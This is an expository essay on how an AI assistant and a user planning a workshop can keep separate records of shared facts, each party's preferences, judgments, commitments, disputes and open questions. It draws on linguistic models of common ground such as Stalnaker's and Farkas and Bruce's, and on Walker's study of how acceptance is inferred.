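# How collaborating agents should track common ground, preferences and disagreements

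## Five kinds of thing a collaboration has to keep track of

Common ground is what the parties to a conversation openly treat as settled for the purposes of their work together. The philosopher Paul Grice brought the term into the study of language in lectures in 1967 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, 2024), and theorists have since used it to explain how people understand one another while leaving most of what they rely on unsaid. AI researchers have taken up the idea as assistants have moved from answering questions to working on plans with people. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) argues that a system needs little common ground to handle a one-off request, but a good deal of it once the two sides have to negotiate goals, update assumptions and repair misunderstandings.

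Much of what comes up in such work never becomes common ground, though, and some of it shouldn't. People have wishes their partners do not share, make assessments their partners reject, and leave questions unresolved. Anyone who keeps a record of the collaboration, whether in their head, in a shared document or in an assistant's memory file, has to track what kind of thing each item is and whose it is.

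In an invented example, a user and an AI assistant are planning a one-day workshop. Both have mentioned that the budget is 8,000 euros. The user wants to hold the workshop in the old library, where the group first met years ago. The assistant thinks the college would be better because its rooms are larger. How much room size matters depends on whether more than 50 people will come, but the user says about 40 will and the assistant says about 60. Neither knows whether the library has step-free access.

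| What came up | Kind | Whose it is | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The budget is 8,000 euros | shared fact | both parties' | a new figure that both learn of |
| The old library as the venue | preference | the user's | a change in what the user wants |
| The college would serve better | judgment | the assistant's | evidence about the two buildings |
| More than 50 people will come | dispute | the assistant says yes, the user says no | either party withdrawing its claim |
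| Does the library have step-free access? | unresolved question | nobody has an answer | a reply from the library |

If the assistant records an item as the wrong kind of thing, it will later revise the item for the wrong reasons. Suppose the user wants to use the old library, and the assistant writes "best venue: old library" in its notes. A week later it learns that the college is cheaper as well as larger, and it changes the entry to "best venue: college". That would be a reasonable update to a factual claim, but the notes no longer record the user's wish, even though nothing the assistant learned had any bearing on what the user wants.

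The uncorrected entry can also mislead a third person who reads it. A colleague takes over the planning, asks which venue is best, gets the answer "the old library" and assumes that somebody compared the venues. *Beliefs, Commitments, and Ad Baculum Arguments* (2022) describes a harsher version called "argument laundering", in which one person threatens another into dropping a point, and an observer unaware of the threat later takes the silence as a sign that the point was not worth hearing. Nobody was threatened over the library, but the newcomer likewise assumes that evidence supports a position someone took for other reasons.

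A different mistake with attendance is to record only "expected attendance: 50". The same paper retells an example from the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, in which a doctor gives a patient medical reasons to stop smoking and drinking, and the patient offers to stop smoking in return for an occasional glass of wine. People can bargain over what to do, but a bargain doesn't change how the wine affects the patient. Fifty may be a sensible number of lunches to order, but neither party predicted that 50 people would come. If 62 turn up, nobody will be able to tell from the notes whose estimate was better.

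The access question is the easiest of the five to lose, because the only thing to record is that it hasn't been answered. If the notes on the library list its price, capacity and free dates but leave out the entrance, a later reader will probably assume the entrance is accessible, and a participant in a wheelchair may be the first to find out that it isn't.

### Having something in the open

"Both know the budget" can describe three different situations. In the first, the finance office emails the figure separately to the user and the assistant, and neither knows that the other has it. In the second, the user also happens to see the office's email to the assistant. The user now knows that the assistant has the figure, but the assistant doesn't know that the user has it. If the user then asks about a venue that costs 9,000 euros, the assistant may explain that this is over budget, when the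 user already knew that and was thinking of asking for more money. In the third, the office sends one email to both, with both names at the top, so either can say "that's over" and count on the other to understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws nearly the same contrast between separate emails and a joint one, and only the joint email produces common ground.

The joint email adds openness. In *Common Ground*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2002) gives a simple example: two people are sitting in a room one evening when all the lights go out. Neither has to tell the other, because each can see that it happened and that the other noticed. They can also both take for granted whatever they already assumed about power cuts, such as that the clocks stop. Speaking normally works the same way. Once the user has typed "about 40 people will come", both the user and the assistant can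 take for granted that the user said so, whether or not the assistant agrees.

Stalnaker defines a claim as common ground in a group when every member accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, believes that all of them accept it, believes that all of them believe this, and so on without end. He uses acceptance, which is broader than belief, because people can treat something as true for a while without believing it, as the two planners do if they base a draft budget on 50 lunches.

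The endless chain seems like more than any mind could hold, and some theorists cut it off after a few steps. The Encyclopedia describes a different solution from David Lewis, another philosopher. He argued that an open situation gives everyone in it a reason to believe each further step, but nobody has to work through them all. The choice between these accounts hardly matters for people planning a workshop. They need to know whether there was some event, such as a joint email or an exchange in the chat, that each party could see the other taking in.

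It follows from the definition that each party has only its own view of what is common ground, and the two views can differ without anyone noticing. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice looks at the baby girl in Bob's arms and asks how old "he" is. Bob hears the mistake and can correct it. An assistant that writes "venue agreed: old library" in its memory file may be just as wrong, but the other party may never see the entry to correct it. Such a note records only the assistant's estimate of the common ground.

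### From something said to something settled

Saying something does not by itself add it to the common ground. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argue that speakers and listeners have to establish together, for each utterance, that the listeners have understood it. Psychologists call this grounding. The understanding only has to be good enough for what the parties need it for, or "sufficient for current purposes", as Clark and Brennan (1991) put it in *Grounding in communication*. "Eight thousand" is enough to rule out the grand hotel, but before the user signs a contract, the two should establish whether the figure includes tax. People usually rely on slight evidence of understanding, and an acknowledgment, a fitting reply or continued attention is often enough.

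Clark's criterion concerns understanding, not agreement. The assistant can understand that the user expects 40 people and still expect 60. Understanding is therefore enough to ground the fact that someone made a claim, but to ground the claim itself, the other party also has to accept it.

Poelitz and colleagues doubt that mutual knowledge and mutual belief are the right goals when one partner is a language model. A model that learned from human conversation may repeat the user's terms and settle on the user's descriptions out of something like linguistic habit, without any shared plan. They suggest looking instead at whether the two partners coordinate their actions. An older way to avoid the problem is to track what each party has said it stands by and leave aside what it privately believes.

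### Going on record

That approach comes from the philosopher Charles Hamblin. Walton and Johnson (2011), in *Special Issue on Charles Hamblin*, explain that a commitment in Hamblin's model of dialogue is a proposition that someone has gone on record as accepting. Each participant has a separate set of commitments, and moves in the conversation add commitments to the set or remove them. Teaching notes from McMaster University on Hamblin's book *Fallacies* describe these sets as stores, which track every speaker's commitments turn by turn. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, stresses that such a set is a profile others reconstruct from what a person says and does, not a state of mind.

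A public commitment is a claim or course of action that a party has openly taken on and that others can hold it to, whatever it privately thinks. The user who said "about 40" may privately worry about 70, but is still committed to 40 until they take it back. The same holds for the assistant. The notion is especially useful there because others can see that the assistant said "about 60" and ask what the figure is based on without having to decide whether a language model has beliefs.

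Walton adds that some commitments are unstated, and others infer them from a person's general position or past conduct. If the user has insisted on full access at every earlier event, the assistant can fairly presume that the user would not want a building with steps at the door. Walton's advice in such cases is to ask whether the person is committed to the point. An assistant that stores its inference as the user's own statement without asking has made another classification error.

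Public commitments also give a clear account of disputes. The parties to a dispute have committed themselves to claims that cannot both be true. The record should list each claim under its owner and keep both out of the common ground, which is how *On Reacting to Assertions and Polar Questions* (Farkas and Bruce, 2009) treats people who agree to disagree. The common ground should still include the fact that each party made its claim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred tells his neighbour Barney that he saw a squirrel on the roof. Barney doubts it, so he accepts that Fred is committed to the claim but does not commit to it himself.

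Preferences work similarly. The two planners can have it as common ground that the user wants the old library without having it as common ground that the old library is the best venue. When somebody leaves out "the user wants", the record of a preference turns into a claim about the venue.

### Wanting, judging, undertaking, endorsing

A preference is one party's ordering of possible outcomes. It often depends on conditions, and it is often partial. For example, the user may rank the library above the college and have no view about the town hall. A judgment is one party's assessment of what is true, likely or best. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what would show the party to be mistaken. The user can still want the library without being mistaken if the college turns out to be cheaper, but the assistant's judgment loses its main support if the college has closed its large rooms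 for repairs. One person can consistently hold a preference and a judgment that favor different options, as in "the college would be more practical, and I still want the library."

Undertakings and endorsements are public commitments, whereas preferences and judgments can stay private. An undertaking is a commitment to act in a certain way. In the Encyclopedia's example, someone who says "I'll feed the cat" both expresses an intention and commits to doing it. De Brabanter and Dendale point out that several theorists reserve the word "commitment" for promises, pledges and similar acts. An endorsement is a commitment to the claim that an option is good or best. It is a kind of assertion, and on an influential view that Marsili discusses in *The definition of assertion*, anyone who asserts something commits to its truth. On some accounts, the speaker must also give reasons if someone challenges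 the claim.

Undertakings and endorsements fail in different ways. An assistant that says "I'll book the library" and never does has broken an undertaking, whether or not the library is a good choice. If it says "the library is your best choice" without any basis, it has given a poor endorsement, even if it books the room promptly.

Commitments and beliefs differ most plainly in bargaining. In a negotiation, as Walton notes, a commitment is a concession made in the hope of getting one in return, not an assertion that something is true. Suppose the user offers to drop the conference dinner if the assistant will plan around the library. The assistant can accept without changing its assessment of the college. According to the Encyclopedia, a man who promises to mow the lawn must mow it and must not say or imply that he won't. By the same reasoning, as well as making the booking, the assistant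 should stop talking as if the college were still the plan, though it can say that the college would have been the better choice.

Everyday wording obscures most of these distinctions. An assistant that says "Fine, the library then" might be acknowledging what the user wants, agreeing to book the library, or endorsing it as the right choice. If the assistant has only agreed to book it but the user hears an endorsement, the user will tell colleagues at the next meeting that the assistant looked at both venues and recommends the library.

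## A record that separates shared facts from each party's claims

Suppose the user has just typed "The budget is 8,000 euros" and the assistant has not replied. The user has stated the figure to the assistant, so it is more than a private opinion, but it isn't common ground yet. Notes with only two categories, "agreed" and "not agreed", have no good place for it.

Farkas and Bruce, a linguist and a computer scientist, built a model of conversation that does have such a place. They wanted to explain why people can answer "yes" or "no" to both statements and questions, and why a "no" to a statement causes more trouble. To do that, they had to specify what a statement changes before anyone replies.

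### The parts of the model

Each party has a list of public commitments, which are the claims that the party has openly taken on during the conversation and that the others don't yet share. A claim on the list may be wrong, though Farkas and Bruce assume that by default people commit to what they believe.

The common ground contains the propositions that all parties have confirmed and the background knowledge they share, such as a figure from an earlier joint email. Each party is committed to everything on its own list and everything in the common ground, and its position is coherent as long as those claims are consistent with one another.

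The Table is a stack of open issues, with the newest on top. Statements and questions each add an item to it. Each item pairs the sentence someone used with its meaning, because short replies depend on the wording. For example, "yes, it does" makes sense only after a sentence that it can complete. The parties deal with the top item first, and the conversation can come to a natural end only when the Table is empty.

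The projected set contains the future common grounds towards which the open issues steer the conversation. Each of these futures settles every issue on the Table, meaning that either the claim in question or its negation follows from it. An open yes-or-no question leaves two futures, one for each answer, while a statement leaves one, in which everybody has accepted it. When the Table is empty, the projected set contains only the current common ground.

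Farkas and Bruce point out that anyone who knows the common ground and the Table can work out the projected set. For that reason, Linglib, a library that restates linguistic theories as code for the proof checker Lean, leaves the set out, and people who keep notes by hand can do the same. The set is useful mainly for explaining what a statement does.

### Stating, confirming and sharing a claim

Write x for the speaker, S for the sentence and p for the claim it expresses. A statement makes three changes:

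1. New DC(x) = old DC(x) ∪ {p}. The claim goes on the speaker's list of commitments.
2. New Table = push(⟨S, {p}⟩, old Table). The sentence and its meaning go on top of the stack.
3. New projected set = {c ∪ {p} : c in the old projected set}, minus any sets that are inconsistent. The claim goes into every future that can still contain it.

When a speaker makes a claim, the fact that they made it enters the common ground, but the claim itself does not. Farkas and Bruce take from Stalnaker the idea that this fact is added automatically, then do not consider it further.

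A party can confirm a claim p only if the statement is on top of the Table and p is on the list of the party who made it. If party y confirms, the only change is that y's own list gains p, so new DC(y) = old DC(y) ∪ {p}.

Farkas and Bruce's auxiliary operation M′ runs whenever a move leaves the same claim on every party's list. It adds the claim to the common ground and deletes it from the individual lists. It also removes from the top of the Table every item that the enlarged common ground decides.

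In the following table, p is the claim that the budget is 8,000 euros and s is whatever the two planners shared beforehand.

| Stage | User's list | Assistant's list | Table | Common ground | Projected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone mentions money | empty | empty | empty | s | {s} |
| The user states the budget | p | empty | "The budget is 8,000 euros" | s | {s ∪ {p}} |
| The assistant confirms with "right" | p | p | "The budget is 8,000 euros" | s | {s ∪ {p}} |
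| M′ has run | empty | empty | empty | s ∪ {p} | {s ∪ {p}} |

The last two rows describe the same moment, since M′ takes effect as part of the confirming move. The projected set stays the same from the second row on. The user's statement set the projected common ground, and the assistant's reply made it the actual common ground.

Planning usually involves several open issues at once. Suppose the assistant had asked whether the library has step-free access, and then whether the budget was above 7,000 euros. The user's statement goes on top of both questions. When the assistant accepts the statement, M′ removes it along with the budget question, which the common ground now answers. The access question is still open and returns to the top.

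With a third planner, one confirmation isn't enough. Farkas's *The Grammar of Polarity Particles in Romanian* extends the model to conversations among several people, where M′ applies only once the claim is on everyone's list. If the user and the assistant have both committed to 8,000 euros but a colleague from finance has not, the figure stays on two lists and on the Table. The model has no smaller common ground for the two who agree.

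### Why a statement is only a proposal

Stalnaker's 1978 account comes close to this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* summarizes it, what someone asserts enters the common ground when the others accept it. Farkas and Bruce also have accepted content enter the common ground, but they give far more weight to the period before acceptance.

The possible replies in that interval show why. After "The budget is 8,000 euros", the assistant could say "right", "no, it isn't" or "why do you think so?" If the statement alone had changed the common ground, "right" would add nothing, "no, it isn't" would contradict something both parties already treated as settled, and "why do you think so?" would be a request for reasons to believe something both had already accepted.

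A "no" also has different effects after a statement and after a question. If the user asks whether the budget is 8,000 euros and the assistant says no, the user has claimed nothing and can accept the answer. If the user states the figure and the assistant says no, the user's list contains the claim and the assistant's contains its negation. No consistent future common ground can contain both, so the projected set is empty, and Farkas and Bruce say the conversation is in crisis. The parties can settle the issue only if one of them takes a claim back, but they can also agree to leave it unsettled. The common ground stays consistent because neither claim has entered it.

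Romanian grammar reflects this difference. Besides *da* for "yes" and *nu* for "no", Romanian has a particle, *ba*, for reversing what someone has just said. A speaker can use it to contradict "Ana left" but not to give a negative answer to "Did Ana leave?" But when the earlier sentence is negative, *ba* works after both statements and questions, so it isn't purely a sign of contradiction. Farkas and Bruce attribute this to a second factor, the awkwardness of replying positively to a negative sentence. The positive cases still count against any theory in which a statement and a question leave the conversation in the same state.

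Treating a statement as only an entry on the speaker's list would be the opposite mistake. Farkas and Bruce raise this objection to the linguist Christine Gunlogson, whose account treats that entry as a statement's main effect. People who notice a disagreement are supposed to signal it early. If they were only stating their opinions, with no pressure to build a shared view, a mismatch between two lists would be harmless and nobody would have to mention it.

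Farkas and Bruce's operators define a statement's effects by its form and the state of the conversation, not by what the speaker secretly wants. The user might name 8,000 euros hoping the assistant will object and argue for more, but the three changes would be the same.

### Other ways to divide the record

At one point in the workshop example, both parties have accepted the budget, the user has said that 40 people will come, the assistant has said 60, and the access question is open.

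A single shared set like Stalnaker's contains the budget and the facts that the user said 40 and the assistant said 60. It doesn't record whether anyone still stands by either estimate, and it has no list of open questions. One could add propositions such as "the user is committed to 40", but this would require separate rules for when to add and remove them, which the other models supply.

Linglib's *Assertion Theories* compares six accounts and marks Stalnaker's as failing to separate commitment from belief. That is fair to the simple version, which treats common ground as just common belief, but less fair to his 2002 version, which defines common ground in terms of acceptance.

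Separate commitment sets, as in Hamblin's and Gunlogson's models, can record both attendance estimates, with 40 in the user's set and 60 in the assistant's. The budget is in both sets, and the shared claims are those that occur in every set. But such sets alone don't distinguish a claim the other party has yet to answer from one on which the parties have agreed to differ, because either claim is in only one party's set. In Farkas and Bruce's model, only the unanswered claim is also on the Table.

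As Farkas and Bruce describe it, the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg's model combines a shared store called FACTS with a "dialogue game board" for each participant, which has public and private parts. The private part can hold an unspoken doubt about attendance. The boards can also differ, so the model can represent parties who have different views of where the conversation stands. Farkas and Bruce draw a single diagram for everyone and leave out private states. Ginzburg also puts the open questions in a partial order, so two can be open with neither ahead of the other. This suits planning better than a stack, since nobody has to settle the catering before asking about the entrance. Farkas and Bruce didn't need this flexibility for their short examples. They add the projected set, which explicitly represents the futures a move steers towards, something most earlier models didn't do.

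*Agreement and Disputes in Dialogue* (Lascarides and Asher, 2008) uses a separate structure for each speaker at every turn. Each structure contains the speaker's claims and the connections between them, such as one claim explaining another. Labelling the parts of a single shared structure with speakers' names isn't enough. For example, one person says that John went to Harrods, another adds that he bought a suit, and the first continues that he then entered the food halls. By continuing the story this way, the first person becomes committed to John's having bought the suit at Harrods, but name labels would credit that connection only to the person who mentioned the suit.

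Separate structures also record which reasons were given for which conclusions. In another of their examples, someone says John is not a good speaker because he's hard to understand, and the reply is "I agree he's hard to understand." The person replying accepts the reason but hasn't accepted the conclusion. The user can do the same when the assistant says the college is better because its rooms are larger. A plain list can also include "the college has larger rooms", but it doesn't show that the assistant offered this as a reason.

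Lascarides and Asher define agreement as whatever follows from every party's current structure. They don't mark claims as agreed, because someone would have to change the marks if a dispute arose later. A reader can see how a party's position has shifted by comparing its structures from different turns, but has to work out what the parties have agreed from all their structures together. An explicit record of the common ground is more practical for workshop notes, where a colleague may need the budget in a hurry, provided somebody keeps the earlier versions.

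### What the model leaves out

Farkas and Bruce allow parties to be committed only to propositions, so the record has no separate category for preferences. The user's wish for the old library can be recorded as the proposition "the user wants the old library", but the notation doesn't distinguish this report of a preference from a judgment such as "the old library is the best venue". If the user ranks several venues, or wants the library only if it is free in May, the ranking or condition has to be part of the proposition.

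Commitments to act have the same problem. "The assistant will book the library" can go on the assistant's list, but only as a claim about the future. If the assistant doesn't book it, the claim was false, but the list doesn't show that the assistant also failed to do something it had committed to doing. Some other formal models record commitments to act separately from commitments to claims. Farkas and Bruce note that in Asher and Lascarides's framework, what counts as settled includes requests that a party has publicly committed to carrying out.

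Statements of taste are a harder case because they look like ordinary claims. "The library is charming" is grammatically about a building, but it matters whose taste is in question. Duff (2019), in *The Locus of Commitment*, links the person whose taste counts to the person who takes on the commitment. The relevant taste is normally the user's when the user states that the library is charming, and the assistant's when the user asks whether it is. If Duff is right, such an entry loses part of its meaning when M′ moves it into the common ground, because M′ deletes the owner's name.

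The lists also don't record how confident a party is, so "Definitely 40" and "40, at a guess" produce the same entry. Of the six theories that Linglib compares, only the linguist Sven Lauer's represents confidence.

The lists also don't show where a claim came from. When the assistant confirms the user's budget figure, two parties appear to have vouched for it, although the assistant may know only what the user typed. In later work, Gunlogson tags each commitment with its source. According to Linglib's *Source-Marked Commitments*, the other party can ask the source of a claim "Why do you think that?", and the source can ask a party who has only adopted the claim "Is that really what you think?" The workshop notes could say "8,000 euros, according to the user", so that a later reader would know whom to ask. Farkas and Bruce consider source tags fully compatible with their model.

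The entry also leaves out scope. It looks the same whether the 8,000 euros is for this workshop or for every workshop, and whether or not it includes tax. Scope isn't among the features on which Linglib compares the six theories, so for now the person keeping the notes has to write it into the claim itself.

Retraction is probably the most troublesome omission in a long collaboration. Farkas and Bruce recognize it as a move but leave it undefined because it is complex. Suppose both planners have accepted a budget of 8,000 euros, and the finance office then cuts it to 7,000. The old figure can be removed because the common ground stores individual propositions. Farkas warns that retraction becomes difficult in models that store only the set of situations still possible. But M′ has deleted the figure from both parties' lists to avoid storing it twice, so the lists no longer show who stated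 it. A usable record would have to keep the fact that the user made the statement, which Farkas and Bruce chose not to add automatically.

### Commitments about what the other party said

So far, everyone has agreed about what each party is committed to, but in practice people often argue about that. *Dynamics of Public Commitments in Dialogue* (Venant and Asher, 2015) gives an example in which someone says that they have a piano lesson in ten minutes, that the shop will be closed when they get back, and that there is no more beer. Their partner refuses to go and get any. Both accept that the beer has run out, but the first person protests that they never asked the partner to get more, and the partner insists that they did.

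Farkas and Bruce suggest putting what a sentence implies on the Table next to what it literally expresses, so that a partner can react to either. Venant and Asher go further and represent what each party takes the other to have committed to. If Cᵤ p means that the user is committed to p, then Cₐ Cᵤ p means that the assistant is committed to the user's being committed to p. Suppose the user remarks that the college has no lift, and the assistant answers, "All right, since you've ruled out the college, I'll cancel the viewing." The user only mentioned the lift, but the assistant is now committed to the claim that the user has ruled out the college, which the user may want to dispute.

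A plain "OK" is hard to describe in these terms. Venant and Asher (2015) set out a dilemma in *OK or not OK?*. On a strong reading of statements, as soon as the user says that the budget is 8,000 euros, everybody is committed to the claim that the user has committed to that figure, to the claim that everybody is committed to that, and so on without end. They call this a common commitment. An "OK" could then only express agreement, but people also say "OK" to things they plainly don't believe. In their example, a questioner asks whether someone had an account at a certain bank, hears "No sir", and says "OK" only to register the answer.

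On a weak reading, the statement commits only the person who makes it, and each acknowledgment adds a single level. The assistant's "OK" commits the assistant to the claim that the user is committed to 8,000 euros, and a further "OK" from the user adds another level. No finite number of acknowledgments produces a common commitment. Venant and Asher prove that the strong reading is equivalent to the weak one followed by the infinite series of all possible acknowledgments. An "OK" can't create the common commitment by itself either. If it could, a partner could bind someone who had said they didn't want to attend a meeting by replying "OK" and thanking them for agreeing to go.

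The extra levels matter when somebody later denies what they said. A person who has committed to a claim can still say "I never said that" without contradiction, even though it is a lie, because someone can consistently be committed to p and to not having committed to p. After a common commitment, the same denial does contradict the person's other commitments. Venant and Asher therefore treat "OK" as ambiguous between a single level and all of them, and they propose a confirming question to settle which is meant. In the bank example, the questioner asks, "So you're saying that you did not have a bank account at Credit Suisse?" If the answer had been "yes" and had been acknowledged, any later denial would have contradicted the speaker's other commitments.

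The answer in the example is a correction that withdraws the earlier "no", because there was an account after all. Farkas and Bruce left this kind of move undefined. Venant and Asher model it by returning to the person's commitments from before the mistaken answer and applying the correction there. They add that someone who keeps correcting themselves loses credibility unless they can explain the changes.

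Two planners who work in a written chat have an easier time than the questioner. Both can scroll up to "The budget is 8,000 euros", so the user can't easily deny having typed it. The strong reading assumes that messages arrive perfectly and are unambiguous. A chat log comes close to meeting the first assumption but doesn't help with the second. The assistant still has to ask whether the 8,000 euros include tax, and whether the remark about the lift was meant to rule out the college.

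## What counts as accepting a statement

When the user says the budget is 8,000 euros and the assistant answers "right", Farkas and Bruce's confirmation rule commits both parties to the figure. People usually answer less directly. The assistant might reply "8,000 euros, okay" or "then we can't afford the grand hotel", or move on to catering. The user then has to infer whether the assistant has accepted the figure.

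Walker (1996), in *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*, studied how people infer whether a statement has been accepted or rejected, mostly using 55 conversations from a radio programme in which an expert gave callers financial advice. Walker concentrated on replies that listeners have to interpret, setting aside explicit ones such as "I agree".

### From "I agree" to silence

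| The assistant's reply to "The budget is 8,000 euros" | What the reply shows | Has the assistant accepted the figure? |
|---|---|---|
| "I agree, it's 8,000" | It understood the claim and takes a position on it | Yes |
| "8,000 euros" | It received the words | Probably, if it raises no objection |
| "Then we can't afford the grand hotel" | It understood the claim well enough to draw a conclusion | Yes, because the conclusion depends on the figure |
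| "What shall we do about catering?" | It had a chance to object and didn't | Probably, if it read the message |
| No reply | Possibly nothing | Unknown |

An explicit "I agree" is the clearest sign of acceptance, although it may cover only part of what the other person said. "I understand" is easy to mistake for agreement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes a scoring guide with separate scores for acknowledgment and agreement. A reply such as "I understand that being in the office helps you feel more connected" can earn up to four points for acknowledging the other person's view, even if the speaker disagrees with it. Agreeing with everything earns no points for agreement unless the reply names a value, goal or concern that the two people share.

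Repeating a statement is weaker evidence of accepting it. When the radio expert advises one caller to put some money into a two-and-a-half-year certificate, the caller answers "Put that in a 2 and a half year." According to Walker, a caller who replies this way asserts understanding and only implies acceptance. The implication depends on the conventions that people react to a statement in the next turn and show any disagreement they notice as soon as possible. A caller who repeats the advice at that point without objecting has therefore probably accepted it. Tone of voice can turn the repetition into a question, though. Walker coded the final tone of 67 replies that immediately restated what the other speaker had said or spelled out what followed from it. In the 24 that ended on a high rise, the speaker was questioning it. In a written chat, only the question mark distinguishes questioning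 a figure ("8,000 euros?") from repeating it ("8,000 euros").

A reply can also depend on a claim without repeating it. In an example from Asher and Lascarides's *Commitments, Beliefs and Intentions in Dialogue*, one person says "Max fell" and the other answers "John pushed him." The answer explains why Max fell, so the second speaker is now publicly committed to the claim that he fell as well. "Then we can't afford the grand hotel" commits the assistant to the budget in the same way. Such a reply can be better evidence than a repetition, because a listener can repeat words without understanding them. But "If it's 8,000, we can't afford the grand hotel" does not commit the assistant to that figure.

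If one party moves on to the next topic, the other can reasonably guess that it accepted the statement, as long as both follow the convention of objecting early. This guess is riskier in a chat than on the radio, because a user can send three messages in a row, and an assistant that answers the last one may have overlooked the first.

Silence is the weakest evidence of acceptance. The caller and the expert are both on the line, so each knows that the other has had a chance to object. An assistant that writes "I'll plan for 60 unless you tell me otherwise" late at night and has no reply by morning doesn't know this, because the user may have closed the window before the message arrived.

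### Replies that sound like acceptance

Walker shows that a reply can reject a statement without contradicting it, so checking for contradictions is not enough to tell whether the statement was accepted. Suppose one person says "There's a man in the garage" and the other replies "There's something in the garage." The reply follows from the first statement but still rejects it, because someone who agreed would have no reason to switch to the vaguer word.

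Such replies can be hard to tell from harmless partial repetitions. After "Sue's house is on Chestnut Street", the reply "on Chestnut Street" accepts the claim, although it leaves out Sue and her house. After "We bought these pajamas in New Orleans for me", the reply "We bought these pajamas in New Orleans" disputes who the pajamas are for. Walker explains that every statement has a focus, which is the part presented as its main information. The first reply repeats the focus, "on Chestnut Street", while the second omits it, "for me". A reply that omits the focus, or replaces it with a different or more general term, normally signals rejection. So if the assistant says that the college has large rooms and a lift, and the user answers "It has large rooms," the assistant should not record the lift as agreed.

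People also reject claims by talking about what they or others believe. One caller, on hearing that some interest is taxable, says they thought the bank would wait until the end of the 30 months. Another, whose claim the expert has doubted, answers "That's what they told me," citing another authority against the expert. People resist proposals in a similar way. When the expert suggests cashing in some insurance policies, a caller replies, "I wasn't considering cashing the policies, I was considering borrowing the money." Although the verb is in the past tense, the expert has to infer that the caller still intends to borrow. "I thought the budget was 10,000" is harder to interpret, since it could express doubt about the new figure or surprise just before accepting it.

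To explain how a mere hint can keep a claim out of the common ground, Walker grades the evidence. Someone who makes a statement assumes that the listener is paying attention, hears it correctly, understands it, draws the intended conclusions and accepts it. At first each assumption is only a hypothesis. Any reply that raises no objection turns them all into defaults, which people can rely on until something counts against them. Some replies also give direct linguistic evidence for particular assumptions:

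- "uh huh" for attention;
- a repetition for attention and hearing;
- a paraphrase for understanding as well;
- a stated inference for the intended conclusions too.

None of these lifts acceptance above a default. A conclusion that rests on several assumptions is only as secure as the weakest of them.

The grades explain how an implied meaning can reject the claim that there is a man in the garage. Implied meanings normally give way to what is already established, which is why someone can say "Kim ate some of the cookies, and in fact all of them" without contradiction. If the claim had entered the common ground as soon as the first person made it, the implied "it's not a man" would have no effect. In Walker's model, the claim is still only a hypothesis at that point, so the implied rejection, which is a default, overrides it.

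Walker's collection was small, and Walker alone decided which replies counted as acceptances. It also contained many repetitions by callers who could hear the expert well. Although a repetition is evidence that the caller heard the expert, these callers may have repeated the expert's words to invite the expert to say more.

### Agreeing without believing

For Walker, accepting an assertion means coming to believe it. A case that Asher and Lascarides take from Gaudou and colleagues suggests that people can agree with a claim without believing it. One person tells a friend that a third person, who can't hear them, is stupid, and the friend agrees. Later, when the third person can hear them, the same speaker tells the friend that the third person is smart, and the friend says "That's right." The two friends have now agreed aloud on both claims. If agreement were shared belief, both would believe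 a contradiction and would be irrational, but the obvious explanation is that they are being insincere. Asher and Lascarides therefore define agreement by what people have publicly committed themselves to, and use a separate rule to connect commitment to belief.

They write P(a,D) φ for "a is publicly committed, towards the group D, to the claim φ". The main rules are:

1. People are committed to whatever follows from their commitments.
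2. People who are committed to something are also committed to being so committed, and if they aren't committed to it, they are committed to not being so.
3. A commitment towards a group is also a commitment towards every smaller group within it.
4. Two people are jointly committed to a claim exactly when each of them is committed to it.

Their logic of belief has one further rule, that nobody believes a contradiction. They leave this rule out for commitment because people do publicly commit themselves to incompatible claims.

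Let a be the first speaker, b the friend and c the third person, and let s be the claim that c is smart, with "stupid" as its negation. The private remark gives P(a,{a,b}) ¬s. The later remark gives P(a,{a,b,c}) s and, by the third rule, also P(a,{a,b}) s. The first speaker is therefore committed to both s and ¬s towards the friend, but only to s towards the whole group, so of the two listeners only the friend can detect the insincerity.

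The speaker hasn't taken anything back. Asher and Lascarides contrast this with someone who says "It's raining", hears "No, it's not" and answers "Oh, you're right." That person also denies their earlier statement, but has withdrawn it and so has one consistent commitment.

Under the default rule that Asher and Lascarides call Sincerity, someone who is committed to a claim normally believes it. The third person has heard only praise and so concludes that the speaker means it. The friend has reason to infer a belief from each remark, but the two beliefs conflict, so the friend infers neither. The friend knows that the speaker has been insincere but doesn't know which remark, if either, was honest. Asher and Lascarides prove that when nothing blocks the default, a claim both parties are committed to is normally also a mutual belief. This is why the difference between commitment and belief rarely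 matters in everyday conversation.

Their logic permits contradictory commitments, but everything follows from a contradiction, so by the first rule the speaker is committed, towards the friend, to every claim. Asher and Lascarides acknowledge that if the friend endorses the second remark too, then anything counts as agreed between the two. For a practical record, it is safer to keep the conflicting statements as separate entries, each labelled with its audience, and to draw no conclusions from the pair. For example, a user might tell the assistant privately that a caterer is unreliable and then praise the caterer's reliability in a group chat. Without the audiences, the assistant's notes would make it look as if the user had changed their mind.

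### Accepting something for a purpose

The friends in that example are insincere, but people can also agree to something they don't believe without deceiving anyone in a way that matters. *Goal-oriented Dialog as a Collaborative Subordinated Activity involving Collective Acceptance* (Saget and Guyomard, 2006) describes Tom and Laura, who once had lunch in Berlin at a restaurant called Chez Dominique. Laura then leaves the city for two years, and the restaurant changes its name to Restaurant la Petite Maison. Tom knows this, but Laura doesn't. When she comes back and suggests lunch at "Chez Dominique", Tom says "Ok."

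If that exchange created a mutual belief about the restaurant's name, Tom would have to believe something he knows to be false. If he were only going along with what Laura takes them both to believe, his reply would be a deception. Saget and Guyomard think both descriptions miss the purpose of the conversation, which is to get two people to the same restaurant. They propose that in task-oriented dialogue, the common ground consists of collective acceptances, in which one party proposes to treat something in a certain way and the other accepts. A proposal calls for a response, so a listener who doesn't accept it should make a counterproposal or ask for a different one.

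The purpose determines how much falsehood the parties can tolerate. Saget and Guyomard contrast the restaurant with a postal address. If Tom asks whether to send a letter to an address in London, Laura may know which home he means, but the letter won't arrive unless the address is correct. The user and the assistant can similarly keep calling the venue "the old library" after the university has renamed it, until someone has to put the name on a contract.

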